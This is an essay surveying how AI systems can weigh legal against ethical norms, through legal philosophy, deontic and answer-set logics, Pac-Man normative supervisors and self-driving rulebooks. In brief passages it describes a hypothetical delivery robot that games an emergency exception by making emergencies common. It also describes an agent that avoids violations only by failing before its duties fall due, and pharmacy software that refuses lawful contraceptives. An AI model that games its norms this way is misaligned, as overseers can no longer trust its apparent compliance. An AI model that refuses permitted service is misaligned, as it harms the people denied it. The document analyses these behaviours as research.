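Dworkin used the case in the 1960s to argue that law includes principles as well as rules, and that principles are part of the law partly because of their moral appeal. If he was right, the machine had an incomplete description of the law. A positivist can reply that earlier courts had already used the principle, so it had a source like any other piece of common law. The programmer could then add it, but not as a strict rule, because the law lets some people profit from their wrongs, for example when a trespasser who has occupied land openly for many years becomes its owner. So someone has to decide how much weight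 to give the principle against other considerations.

Many American states now have statutes that stop killers from inheriting from their victims. In those states, a programmer can encode Elmer's case without a general principle about wrongdoing.

#### Exclusive and inclusive positivists

Legal positivists disagree about what happens when a statute uses a word like "unconscionable". *Exclusive positivists*, including Raz, hold that moral merit can never be part of what makes something law. They argue that law is supposed to settle questions with authority, which it can't do if people have to reopen the moral argument to find out what the law is. On this view, the statute directs judges to apply a standard from outside the law, just as a Texas court may apply French law to a contract made in Lyon without French law becoming part of Texas law.

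*Inclusive positivists*, including Jules Coleman and Wil Waluchow, hold that a legal system can make morality a test of what is law if its officials accept that test. Hart took this side in the posthumous 1994 postscript to his book. Inclusive positivists still think social facts are fundamental, because morality is a test of law only where officials treat it as one.

The difference affects what a law-only machine should report about an untested contract. If Raz is right, its database of law can be complete without moral rules, and it should report that a court must decide using standards outside the law. If the inclusive positivists are right, the contract may already be void because it is unconscionable, and a machine without moral rules would miss that legal fact. Either way, someone has to make a moral judgement to determine whether Williams keeps her furniture.

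### What a self-contained law-only mode would need

The modest version of the group's claim is plausible. ShadowProver can work from legal premises, and some laws suit it well. For example, it could apply a rule against driving with an alcohol reading of 0.05 or more using a breath test result and a location, without judging whether the driver is dangerous.

For the gun, a self-contained system would need a good deal more:

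- Each rule must carry its source, its dates and its rank, with defences and exceptions encoded as fully as offences.
- A law, or an openly stated design rule, must say what the machine does when someone is about to commit an offence.
- Evaluative terms must get their answers from outside the logic, for instance from statutory definitions, court rulings or a person on duty.
- A way of reasoning from incomplete evidence must replace the assumption that the machine knows what people intend.

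Court rulings are the neatest way to supply the evaluative terms. The database would record that a court found a particular clause unconscionable, and the machine would apply that finding without having to judge the clause. But rulings cover past cases, and the machine would still have to decide whether a new clause is similar enough. A contract-checking program can send doubtful clauses to a lawyer, but there would be no time for that if the system controlled a gun that a man was raising in a car park.

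The gun also has to act before anyone can be sure what the man holding it intends. In a Texas criminal trial, a jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt about the defendant's guilt, including a doubt about whether he acted in self-defence. A gun that used the same standard would stay unlocked in most doubtful cases, and some of those would end in murder. If it locked on suspicion alone, it would sometimes disarm people who were lawfully defending themselves. The criminal standard of proof governs whether the state may punish someone, not whether a device may stop him from firing. A legislature could set a separate standard for guns like this. Until one does, the designers have to choose how much risk to impose on potential murder victims and how much on people defending themselves, because the statutes on murder and self-defence don't specify it.

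## Should an AI system put the law or its ethics first?

The innkeeper's booking software can show her what the law and morality each require and leave the decision to her. A gun lock or a self-driving car can't leave the decision to a person, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does when the two conflict. They could give priority to ethics, give priority to the law, treat the law as a minimum and apply ethics beyond it, or have the machine weigh legal and moral arguments case by case.

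### Ethics first

Unjust laws need people to carry them out. The Fugitive Slave Act depended on marshals, commissioners and ordinary citizens, and many Northerners refused to help. If obedient software had done the marshals' work, far fewer people could have refused. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to comply with the law, but in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* they accept that systems that never resisted it would create new problems, perhaps worse ones.

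But someone has to choose which ethical theory a machine that puts ethics first will follow. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) describes a kitchen robot whose obese owner wants another batch of chocolate muffins. A robot that follows ethical egoism bakes them because the owner will enjoy them, while a utilitarian robot refuses because of the cost to the health service. Either robot goes against the views of people who hold the other theory.

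Rautenbach and Keet also describe a railway control system that can divert a runaway train from five people to one worker. They model four ethical theories. Under utilitarianism or the train company's self-interest, the system should divert the train, while under Kantianism or Christian divine command theory it should not. They propose a standard file format for ethical theories so that a system can switch to its owner's theory. This helps the owner of the kitchen robot but not the people on the track, because the system in this example acts for the train company. Likewise, an innkeeper who shared the government's prejudice could install a theory under which her software would report the guest.

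Designers who ask the public what an AI system should do still have to make ethical choices themselves. In a very large online experiment about self-driving cars, most participants preferred that a car kill one person rather than five. Most also preferred to spare people of high status over people of low status, and fit people over overweight people. Designers who adopted only the first of these preferences would be relying on their own ethics.

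Someone who puts ethics first can reply that nobody needs a complete moral theory to know that handing over a persecuted guest is wrong. That's true, and it supports letting ethics override the law when the wrong is grave and almost every moral view condemns it. It gives much less support for letting a machine override the law whenever its designers' theory recommends it.

### Rightful machines

Ava Thomas Wright takes nearly the opposite view in her 2018 thesis, *Rightful Machines*. She starts from Kant's distinction between duties of right and duties of virtue. Duties of right are those that others may enforce, such as the duty not to steal. Duties of virtue, which she calls ethical duties, also require people to act for the right reasons. Nobody can enforce ethical duties, because threats can make someone behave generously but can't make her do it out of generosity. Kant considers an act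 right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law.

Wright thinks designers should give machines duties of right and leave out ethics. Duties of right are easier to specify because they concern only outward behaviour. For example, the law enforces a promise only if it meets public tests for a contract, such as offer and acceptance. A machine can also fulfil these duties completely without motives. If it pays a debt on time, it has done everything that right requires. And a machine that respects people's rights won't manage their lives for their own good, as the utilitarian kitchen robot does.

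Her deeper argument is that when people dispute their rights, each has an equal claim to judge, so nobody may impose their own answer on the rest. They need public institutions to make the rules and decide disputes. Someone who ignores those institutions and acts on their own judgement wrongs the others, even if that judgement is good. The argument seems even stronger against a company that installs its moral opinions in millions of cars.

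This argument only covers just laws. Kant's test for a just law is whether a whole people could possibly consent to it, and he thought a law that gave one class a hereditary right to rule would fail. Wright puts the test in the logic of necessity and possibility. Let C mean "everyone consents to the public law" and S mean "the law secures certain conditions", such as freedom and equality. Here □ means "justice requires that" and ◇ means "it is possible, as far as justice goes, that":

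□◇C

□(◇C → S)

Therefore □S

The inference needs only axiom K. Justice requires that universal consent be possible, and it isn't possible without the conditions, so justice requires the conditions too.

The statute about persecuted guests presumably fails the test, since the persecuted could hardly agree to it. The statute that requires a housing officer to evict a sick man over a lost payment probably passes, because Kant asks only whether people could consent, not whether they did or would. A rightful machine might therefore protect the guest but help with the eviction. Applying the test to each doubtful statute also requires a moral judgement, so Wright's approach reduces the number of moral questions designers face but doesn't remove them.

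### When two legal duties conflict

In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, Wright uses the trolley problem to distinguish right from ethics. She considers the version in which pushing one man into the trolley's path would save five people. She argues that the duty not to kill the man is a duty of right, and that it takes priority over the ethical duty to save the five. Even if the man had an ethical duty to jump, nobody could rightfully force him to.

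The trolley driver's case is harder. The driver can stay on course and kill five people or turn and kill one, and the duties not to kill the five and not to kill the one are all duties of right. Philippa Foot, who invented the problem, thought the driver should turn because that breaks fewer duties. Wright objects that justice doesn't normally allow violating one person's rights for a greater good, and that it isn't clear why preventing more violations should be an exception.

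She treats the conflict as a fault in the law. Nobody could consent to the state enforcing contradictory duties, because it would be using force arbitrarily. The legislature or a court therefore has to revise the duties until they are consistent. It doesn't matter how they resolve the conflict, and different jurisdictions may choose differently. Until they decide, the driver may legally follow either duty.

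Wright applies this to a self-driving car that can't brake in time for five people who are illegally crossing a motorway. It can swerve, but that would kill a motorcyclist. She expects the manufacturer to program the car to swerve in a jurisdiction where it must pay for deaths regardless of fault, because one death would cost it less than five. She expects the car to drive on in a jurisdiction where the victims' negligence bars their claims. She considers both rules legitimate.

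Wright's example doesn't really show the law resolving a conflict of duties. A rule about compensation determines who pays after a death, not whom the car has to spare. A legislature could deny damages to careless pedestrians and still think the car ought to have swerved. If so, the manufacturer is responding to the damages it would owe, and the conflict between the duties remains.

#### Answer set programming

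Wright borrows a simpler conflict to test different logics. A town requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them from stopping in front of military bases. A local agency then puts a stop sign in front of a base. SDL rules out such conflicts, but Wright wants a logic that can represent them and under which they must still be resolved.

She proposes answer set programming, in which a program lists rules and a solver finds every consistent set of conclusions that the rules support. A programmer could write the town's rules like this, where "stop" tells the driver to stop and "¬stop" tells her not to:

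stop ← sign, not ¬stop

¬stop ← base, not stop

"Not" means the program can't derive what comes after it. So under the top line, the driver must stop if there is a sign, unless the program derives that she mustn't. With a sign and a base, the solver finds two answer sets, one containing "stop" and the other "¬stop". Neither is better supported, so the programmer can see that the law hasn't settled the matter.

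Suppose the town then decides that stop signs take priority. The programmer deletes "not ¬stop" from the top line. The program then derives "stop" whenever there is a sign, which blocks the rule about bases and leaves only one answer set. If she had left out the exceptions in both lines, the rules would have contradicted each other, and the standard method would have returned every statement, just as every statement follows from an inconsistent set in classical logic.

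Wright has some reservations about this approach because a program can rank its rules and give sensible answers for years while the conflict stays in the written law. She suggests that a logic of belief revision might be better, because it makes every addition and deletion of a rule explicit. This seems to be an advantage for a legislature that wants to know what to repair.

The thesis also applies answer set programming to Kant's discussion of whether someone may lie to a murderer to protect a friend. Kant notoriously answered no. If a machine put Kantian right first and accepted his answer, it might refuse to report the innkeeper's guest but couldn't falsely tell the police that he had left.

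### Law-following AI and legal alignment

O'Keefe et al. argue from the law of agency, rather than from Kant, that AI agents should refuse illegal actions. The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as employees. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes their point that this body of law assumes agents have their own duty to obey the law. An accountant who falsifies the books can't excuse herself by saying her employer told her to. Without that duty, employers could profit from harm their agents caused. An AI accountant that obeyed every instruction would give a dishonest employer the same opportunity, and no court could punish the software.

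AI systems currently have no legal duties of their own. O'Keefe et al. would change the law to give them some. According to Kolt and colleagues, developers could instead design AI systems to follow the rules that would apply if the systems were human. A system that writes advertisements, for example, would avoid fraudulent claims by design, whether or not the law of fraud applied to it.

The case for putting the law first rests largely on who wrote the rules. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) quotes John Nay's view that the target of alignment "should be democratically endorsed law". Kolt and colleagues point out that members of the public can write to legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. Public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions, and voters can replace legislators. The public usually has far less influence over the rules a company writes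 for its own AI.

Law also has established ways to settle disputes. People who may never agree on whether an act is moral can usually agree on which court decides whether it is legal. Courts have rules for choosing between jurisdictions, interpreting unclear words and weighing conflicting interests, and each decision gives later courts another example. By comparison, an instruction to "uphold fairness", with a few sample cases, gives an AI system very little guidance.

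Kolt and colleagues hold that a robustly aligned AI system wouldn't comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. This limit comes partly from O'Keefe, a contributor to the paper and a leading advocate of law-following AI. Kolt and colleagues are less certain about laws that are unjust but not monstrous, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. A system that picks which laws to follow could damage the equal application of law, which is one of the reasons for following the law.

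One proposed response is to measure national laws against international human rights. Unlike a company's moral code, human rights treaties have public authors. But the treaties use broad terms, and governments disagree about what those terms require, so an AI system would still need an interpretation. The innkeeper's case would be easy under almost any interpretation, but the tax case would be harder.

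Perfect obedience can be a problem even under good laws. Legislators write speed limits knowing that drivers sometimes break them and that the police don't catch everyone. A self-driving car that never exceeded the limit wouldn't speed even to get someone having a heart attack to hospital. Some legal systems have a necessity defence that can excuse speeding in such an emergency, but a car programmed with only the speed limit would not take it into account.

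*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that existing law, which people made for people, may be ineffective or inappropriate for agents with superhuman abilities. The paper also describes how AI agents may come to make and enforce laws as well as obey them, and so help write the rules that are supposed to control them. That would weaken the best reason for preferring law to a company's ethics, which is that the public makes the law. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving consequential legal decisions to humans.

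### Law as a floor

Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", meaning that it is necessary for an AI system but not sufficient. In a simple version, the machine lists the actions it could take, deletes the illegal ones, and uses ethics to choose among the rest. For example, Pennsylvania law would allow a robot in John Bigan's place either to help the drowning man or to stand by, and it would choose to help on ethical grounds.

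Wright's objection to meddling machines hardly applies here. A robot that pulls a drowning man out of the water neither forces anyone to be ethical nor violates anyone's rights. Her argument is a good reason to stop machines from imposing ethics on people, but not from acting ethically towards them.

To put either the law or ethics first, designers have to know which of their rules are legal and which are ethical. In 2010, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published five rules for people who design, build and use robots. *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (Müller, 2017) criticises them for mixing legal and ethical obligations. One rule says that robots should comply with existing laws and fundamental rights "as far as is practicable". Müller objects that people can't normally claim to obey the law only as far as is practicable.

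Müller thinks that confusing law with ethics does harm in two ways. Readers may treat a legal duty as optional advice and risk punishment, and the chance to make ethical demands that go beyond the law is lost. The rule against deceptive robots covers both legal and ethical duties. A company that deceives customers to sell them a robot is already breaking the law, but deceiving people without financial gain is usually only an ethical matter. Müller recommends stating the law in a particular jurisdiction, adding ethical demands separately, and saying where the law should change.

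Müller calls legal and ethical rules "logically independent", meaning only that an act can be legal but unethical, or ethical but illegal. This counts against the view that one set of rules contains the other, but not against expressing both in a shared logic.

Treating the law as a strict floor doesn't protect the innkeeper's guest. The statute makes it illegal not to report him, so the legal check rules out silence before the ethical check begins. The designer needs an exception, and the safest one probably lets the machine refuse to do what the law commands without letting it do what the law forbids. If the software won't send the guest's name, the police can still look for him themselves, whereas breaking into the police computer to delete his file relies much more heavily on the software's own moral judgement.

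But refusing can also cause harm. A pharmacy's software could refuse to dispense legal contraceptives because its designer disapproved of them. People therefore have to limit the exception to grave wrongs that almost every moral view condemns, and write it down in advance. This resembles Radbruch's test for intolerable laws, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the statute is valid.

The legal check can also rule out every option, as it does at the stop sign in front of the base. The system could then use its ethics to pick the less harmful offence until a court or legislature makes the rules consistent.

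### Letting the stakeholders argue

Some researchers don't want to rank law and ethics. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes software that advises a machine on moral questions. It represents each stakeholder, such as the legal system, the manufacturer or the user, by a set of norms. The software turns these norms into arguments and looks for a recommendation that survives the objections to it. Liao and colleagues don't want the law, the user or the majority always to prevail.

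Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, worked through an example for an earlier version. A smart home detects that a teenager is smoking cannabis in a place where this is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or call the police as well. These are the main arguments:

| Argument | Source | Conclusion | Values behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Tell the parents, so don't call the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
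| B | Law | Call the police | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Don't call the police | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Teenager | Medical use wouldn't count as illegal, so B fails | None |
| E | Sensors | The use is recreational, so D fails | None |

Two arguments attack each other if their conclusions conflict, as A and B do. D attacks B in another way, because its conclusion is that the legal rule does not apply. The software looks for sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and can counter every attack from outside. It keeps the sets to which no further argument can be added. In this case it keeps two sets. B and E together support calling the police, while A, C and E together support leaving the matter to the parents.

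To choose between them, the software compares the values behind each set. Liao and colleagues assume this order, from most to least important: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. Under what they call the *democratic principle*, one set is at least as good as a second if, for every value in the second, the first has a value at least as important. The software chooses the police set because it contains legality, the most important value.

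Under the so-called democratic principle, a set with the top value always beats a set without it. By ranking legality first, the designer has decided the case before the argument starts. If she ranked responsibility first, the house would tell only the parents.

The *elitist principle* gives a different answer. Under it, one set is at least as good as another if every value in the first is at least as important as some value in the second. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so they tie. They tie only because the researchers labelled the legal rule with health as well as legality. With the legality label alone, the police set would have won under this principle too. So the legal argument does worse because the law also protects health, which can't be right.

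The outcome also depends on the facts. If the sensors hadn't shown that the use was recreational, D would have stood and defeated B, leaving only the parents' and manufacturer's arguments for keeping the police out.

In the 2023 version, Liao and colleagues no longer fix an overall order of values or stakeholders. The advisor now has three steps:

1. It compares the arguments that each stakeholder can make alone, which may already settle the matter.
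2. If that fails, it pools the stakeholders' norms and builds new arguments from them.
3. If that fails too, it applies rules about which stakeholder has priority in a particular kind of situation. One example is that the law prevails when someone's life is in danger.

Pooling the stakeholders' norms can produce arguments that no stakeholder could make alone. In the paper's example, a smart speaker detects a possible threat to society. Under the manufacturer's norms, the speaker should collect data without the users' permission, and a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. Under the legal norms, companies doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR. The manufacturer's norm about registration and this legal norm together yield an argument for complying with the GDPR, which attacks the manufacturer's argument for collecting the data.

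Someone still has to write the priority rules for the last step, and those rules may decide the hardest cases. A rule that the law prevails when a life is in danger is sensible for fire alarms but disastrous for the innkeeper's guest. The advantage over a simple ranking is that people can inspect the rule and see when the machine used it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also suggests that the arguments may make decisions easier to explain.

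Rautenbach and Keet object that the earlier version would be hard to scale, because it stores values for particular situations and would need more values for each new situation. Liao and colleagues accept that stakeholders have to foresee morally sensitive situations, and compare this to legislatures amending the law when new dangers appear. But a smart home has no equivalent of the judges who can fill gaps in the law until the legislature amends it.

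### The same house under each answer

The example has a weak point in its account of the law. One of its legal norms says that if there is illegal behaviour, someone should call the police. Few legal systems impose such a general duty on households, least of all for a teenager's cannabis. If the programmer takes this norm out, argument B disappears, and the results change:

| Answer | If the law requires a report | If the law doesn't require one | Does it need a shared logic? |
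|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics first, using the parents' norms | Tell the parents | Tell the parents | No |
| Law first | Call the police | No answer | No |
| Law as a floor, using the parents' norms | Call the police | Tell the parents | No |
| Jiminy's 2018 version | Call the police, or a tie | Tell the parents | Yes |

The answers differ mainly when the law requires a report. Without that duty, a law-first system has no legal instruction to follow, as with the rifle when no law required it to lock. The other approaches all leave the matter to the parents. A programmer is therefore more likely to bring the police to the house by wrongly assuming that the law requires people to report every offence than by choosing the wrong approach.

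The refusal exception wouldn't apply here, since a report about cannabis, though harsh on a teenager, isn't a grave wrong that almost every moral view condemns. So if the law did require a report, an AI system that treated the law as a floor would give the police information that many parents would rather keep at home, which is a drawback of this approach. The remedy would be to change the reporting law, as Müller's approach suggests, instead of letting each manufacturer decide when to ignore it.

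Only the Jiminy advisor needs a fully shared logic. Its stakeholders have to write their norms in one language and agree on which statements conflict so that it can compare their arguments and pool their norms. An ethics-first machine can treat the law as a set of facts about the world, such as the fact that calling the police might give the teenager a criminal record. A law-first machine can leave moral reasoning to the people who decide which laws it should follow.

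If the law serves as a floor, one program can check which plans are legal and another can rank those that pass, even if the two use different logics. The programs only need to share a list of plans. Each plan must be complete, so that the legal check on a drive to hospital also covers wearing a seat belt.

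## What do existing systems show?

Engineers have built several programs that check a machine's plans against a set of norms. A well-known early example is the ethical governor for automated weapons, which Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech described in 2009. Despite its name, it checked plans only against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force.

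As Dennis and Slavkovik explain, the governor is a separate module that intercepts signals from the system that plans an attack. If a signal involves lethal force, the governor gathers evidence about the situation, puts it into logical form and compares the proposed action with its prohibitions and obligations. It vetoes any action that would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled.

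This is close to law-only mode, so if the laws of war allow a strike that most people would call cruel, the governor has no norm that could stop it. Arkin also assumed that the weapon could tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of battle, which may be the hardest part of a soldier's job. The governor's reasoning is ad hoc, with no formal logic behind it, so its conclusions lack the guarantee that a sound theorem prover would provide.

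Engineers later rebuilt the governor for healthcare, so the design doesn't seem to depend on which norms it enforces. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold et al., 2026) names a recent successor, GRACE, which also separates reasoning about norms from pursuing the machine's goals.

### Pac-Man with rules

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) come close to stating that legal and ethical norms can share one logic. They hold that the two kinds of norms differ in origin but not in what follows from them. An engineer can therefore replace the set of norms in their normative supervisor, introduced earlier in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, without changing the logic or the theorem prover.

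The supervisor monitors an agent that has learned to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with numerical rewards. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. If he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for extra points. The researchers added norms such as "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts", which they call the "vegan" norm.

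Each turn, the supervisor translates the positions in the maze into facts and uses defeasible deontic logic to work out which moves the norms forbid. The agent then makes the best of the remaining moves, by its own estimate. These are some of the results, each over 1,000 games:

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
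| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan norm, which forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and hardly affected how often he won. The vast majority of the remaining violations happened when he was trapped between two scared ghosts and every available move risked eating one.

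In these positions, the supervisor recommends the lesser evil, which is the move with the highest score. A move's score is the number of norms applied minus the number defeated. Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea of choosing the lesser evil to Kumārila, a 7th-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas.

Counting norms works well enough in a game with few norms, but it would be a poor way to settle conflicts between a statute and a moral code. Legislators write long lists of detailed rules, while a moral code might contain one sentence against betraying people. If a law on reporting guests had five sections and a programmer encoded each as a separate norm, the law could prevail over the moral code just because its drafters had divided it into more parts.

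The results under the stricter norms show what can go wrong when a supervisor blocks moves by an agent trained without those norms. The agent in the fourth row could have won without touching a power pellet, but it still favored moves the supervisor had ruled out. Its next choice was sometimes to stand still, so it could stay stuck until a ghost caught it.

In another test, the agent had to avoid eating ghosts, but once it had eaten one, it could eat any number for the rest of the game. In 1,000 games, it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. Neufeld and colleagues think the agent had learned from the extra rewards and was getting into more positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost.

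That result matters for encoding legal defences. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to speed in an emergency and earns rewards for arriving early. It might learn to leave so late that emergencies become common, without ever breaking the rule about emergencies. Neufeld and colleagues suggest withholding rewards that the agent would get by breaking a norm.

The supervisor also handled a contrary-to-duty obligation. The researchers added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so standing still. They then replayed a recorded position in which every move broke the vegan norm, and the supervisor recommended only stopping. The demonstration covers a single position, but standard deontic logic fails on this kind of case.

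These experiments are good evidence that defeasible deontic logic can control a learning agent quickly. The theorem prover took about a millisecond on average in the vegan tests. The experiments are much weaker evidence that one system can handle both law and morality, because all eight sets of norms in the study are invented rules for a game, such as requiring Pac-Man to spare blue ghosts.

### When the norms conflict

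In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) rebuilt the supervisor in answer set programming, the method Wright used for the stop sign in front of a military base. They added *weak constraints*, rules the solver may break for a penalty. Each has a weight and a level. The solver first minimizes the total penalty at the highest level, then at the next level down.

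Levels work like the legal maxim that higher law prevails over lower, since no number of breaches at a low level can outweigh one at a higher level. Weights within a level allow Ross's kind of weighing, because small reasons can add up. If keeping a promise has a weight of 3 and each of three small favours has a weight of 1, the two sides are equal. If each favour has a weight of 2, the favours outweigh the promise. One notation can therefore express both fixed priorities and weighing, though someone still has to choose the numbers.

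Hatschka and colleagues tested their version on the same game. Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts per 1,000 games instead of 43, and the average running time fell from about 10 seconds to under 7.

They also report that, under the norm protecting only blue ghosts, their Pac-Man ate fewer of them than it did under the older supervisor, but won less often. They suggest that their Pac-Man would rather lose than eat a ghost. But the score they give for the older supervisor matches a preliminary run of only 100 games. In the full run of 1,000 games, the older supervisor also kept blue ghosts safe and won slightly less often than theirs, so the reported difference may not exist.

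They then wrote a set of norms that can conflict. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for a move after eating either. Protecting the blue ghost takes priority. Over 1,000 games, he ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, so the priority had the intended effect.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) gave a Pac-Man agent two norms it could never satisfy together in a full game. One forbids eating ghosts, and the other, which they call "hungry", requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100. This conflict has the same form as the marshal's case.

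In this design, there is no supervisor to block moves. The researchers describe what counts as breaking each norm in a logic of time, attach a penalty to each breach, and let the agent learn from the penalties. They gave priority to the hungry norm, so the ideal agent would eat exactly one ghost per game. They tried two standard learning methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-networks (DQN):

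| Agent | Games in which it broke the hungry norm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 73% | 3.64 | 85% |
| PPO, both norms | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% |
| DQN, both norms | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |

The PPO agent came very close to the ideal. The DQN agent hardly ate any ghosts, yet it broke the duty to eat one in only 41% of games. In at least half its games, the score must never have reached 100, so the deadline never arrived. An agent can commit few violations because it fails before its duties fall due. Anyone who tests a machine for legal compliance should therefore also check that it still does its job.

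The researchers also explain why they gave up the strict priorities they had used in earlier work. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some small risk of a collision, which the car can avoid by staying in the garage. Under strict priorities, no amount of usefulness can make up for that risk, so the car would never leave.

The same problem arises when law is treated as a floor. Nearly every drive carries some chance of breaking a traffic law, such as by crossing a line to avoid a cyclist. A car that minimised the probability of illegality before considering anything else would stay parked too. Designers can avoid this by checking only whether a plan is illegal given the information available to the car, or by accepting a small risk of breaking the law. Either way, they have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the statutes they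 encoded probably don't specify.

Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 solution is to score each trained agent by a weighted sum. Let s be the agent's average game score as a fraction of the maximum, let fᵢ measure how fully it avoids breaking norm i (from 0 to 1), and let w(i) be that norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. The overall rating is:

s + Σ b^w(i) · fᵢ

Raising the number b brings the system closer to a strict ranking. With b = 10, an improvement of one percentage point on a norm of rank 2 counts as much as ten points on a norm of rank 1. In a test with the hungry norm on top and a ban on eating the orange ghost below it, a higher b improved compliance with the hungry norm only marginally and made compliance with the ban much worse.

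This is a sensible compromise. It would help when a promise to be home by three conflicts with a red light, because a designer could rank traffic law below ethics in general without letting every trivial promise override it. But choosing the value of b is a moral judgement, and the fact that 10 works in Pac-Man is no reason to think it is right for a car.

### Turning a rule into something a machine can check

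Hatschka and colleagues had to translate "don't eat ghosts" into constraints on movement, because their Pac-Man agent can only stop or move in one of four directions. This meant specifying which moves, in which positions, amount to eating a ghost. They forbade moving towards a nearby scared ghost and also forbade standing still when a ghost could walk into Pac-Man. They conclude that even simple obligations can need a substantial number of constraints.

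These translations can also miss cases. In a preliminary run by Neufeld and colleagues, Pac-Man ate a blue ghost without breaking any rule. He and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the game made the ghost edible before deciding who ate whom. The researchers could fix this by adding a rule about dangerous places, because the game is small and they had a record of what happened.

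Broad moral duties need even more detailed specification. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives Pac-Man a duty to be benevolent at all times, on a five-by-three grid with one ghost. The duty has no effect until the programmer adds a rule that eating a person is not benevolent. The logic then derives the right result, but the added rule contains all the moral content. A statute that requires "reasonable" care would likewise need a rule about what such care excludes.

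Researchers have been encoding real statutes in logic since at least the 1980s, when Marek Sergot and his colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Hatschka and colleagues point out that this work focused on whether the Act applied to particular people and didn't deal with obligations or the best thing to do under a set of norms. It is probably easier to encode who counts as a citizen than what a driver must do when two rules clash, because citizenship questions have the form "X counts as Y".

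The difficult part of the Pac-Man work was connecting the rule to the agent's moves, and the rule's wording doesn't specify which moves break it. A language model could save a lot of typing by drafting formal rules from the text of a statute. But even if it translated "don't eat ghosts" perfectly into deontic logic, someone would still have to work out that standing still can break the rule.

The machine also has to recognise the facts its rules mention. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler assume that the agent receives accurate labels for the state of the game, and they note that wrong labels would lead to missed or undeserved penalties. Agents they trained on images of the screen learned simple norms but had trouble telling the ghosts' colours apart, and training failed to produce good results for the conflicting norms. The researchers leave autonomous driving, which has many more norms, for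 future work.

### One order for law, safety and fault

Engineers have come closest to combining legal norms with other norms in their work on self-driving cars. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. The method puts rules from traffic law, ethics, liability and local driving culture into a single order of priority, called a rulebook.

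A rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit of 45 km/h could be:

r(x) = the time for which the car exceeds 45 km/h in outcome x

A court usually needs to know only whether the driver exceeded the limit. The rulebook also measures by how much, so a car that has to speed for a good reason will do so as briefly as possible.

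Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more than x. Some rules can stay unranked relative to each other, so manufacturers can decide those cases.

One of the worked examples closely resembles the delivery van that blocks a lane. The car can take four paths:

| Path | Still blocked? | Crosses the lane line? | Too close to the obstacle? |
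|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: cross the line | No | Yes | No |
| d: cross the line by a longer route | No | Yes | No |

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. If keeping to the lane ranks above keeping a safe distance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If those two priorities are swapped, the order is c, d, b, a. In planning tests with a stationary vehicle, the car followed these priorities and either stayed in its lane or crossed the line.

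Waiting is the worst option in both orders, so a rulebook like this ranks crossing the line above being stuck, regardless of the traffic code. Most drivers may well want this, but it means the designers have decided when the car should break a traffic rule. In another example, the car crosses a double solid line to avoid a collision, which hardly anyone would object to.

The most revealing test concerns fault. While the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, the researchers gave its planner false input indicating that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead. One was coming the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other was correctly in the opposite lane. The car couldn't stop in time. Swerving would give it more distance to brake, and it would hit the vehicle in the opposite lane at a lower speed, but it would be at fault.

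When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car planned to swerve. When it ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the car planned to stay in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

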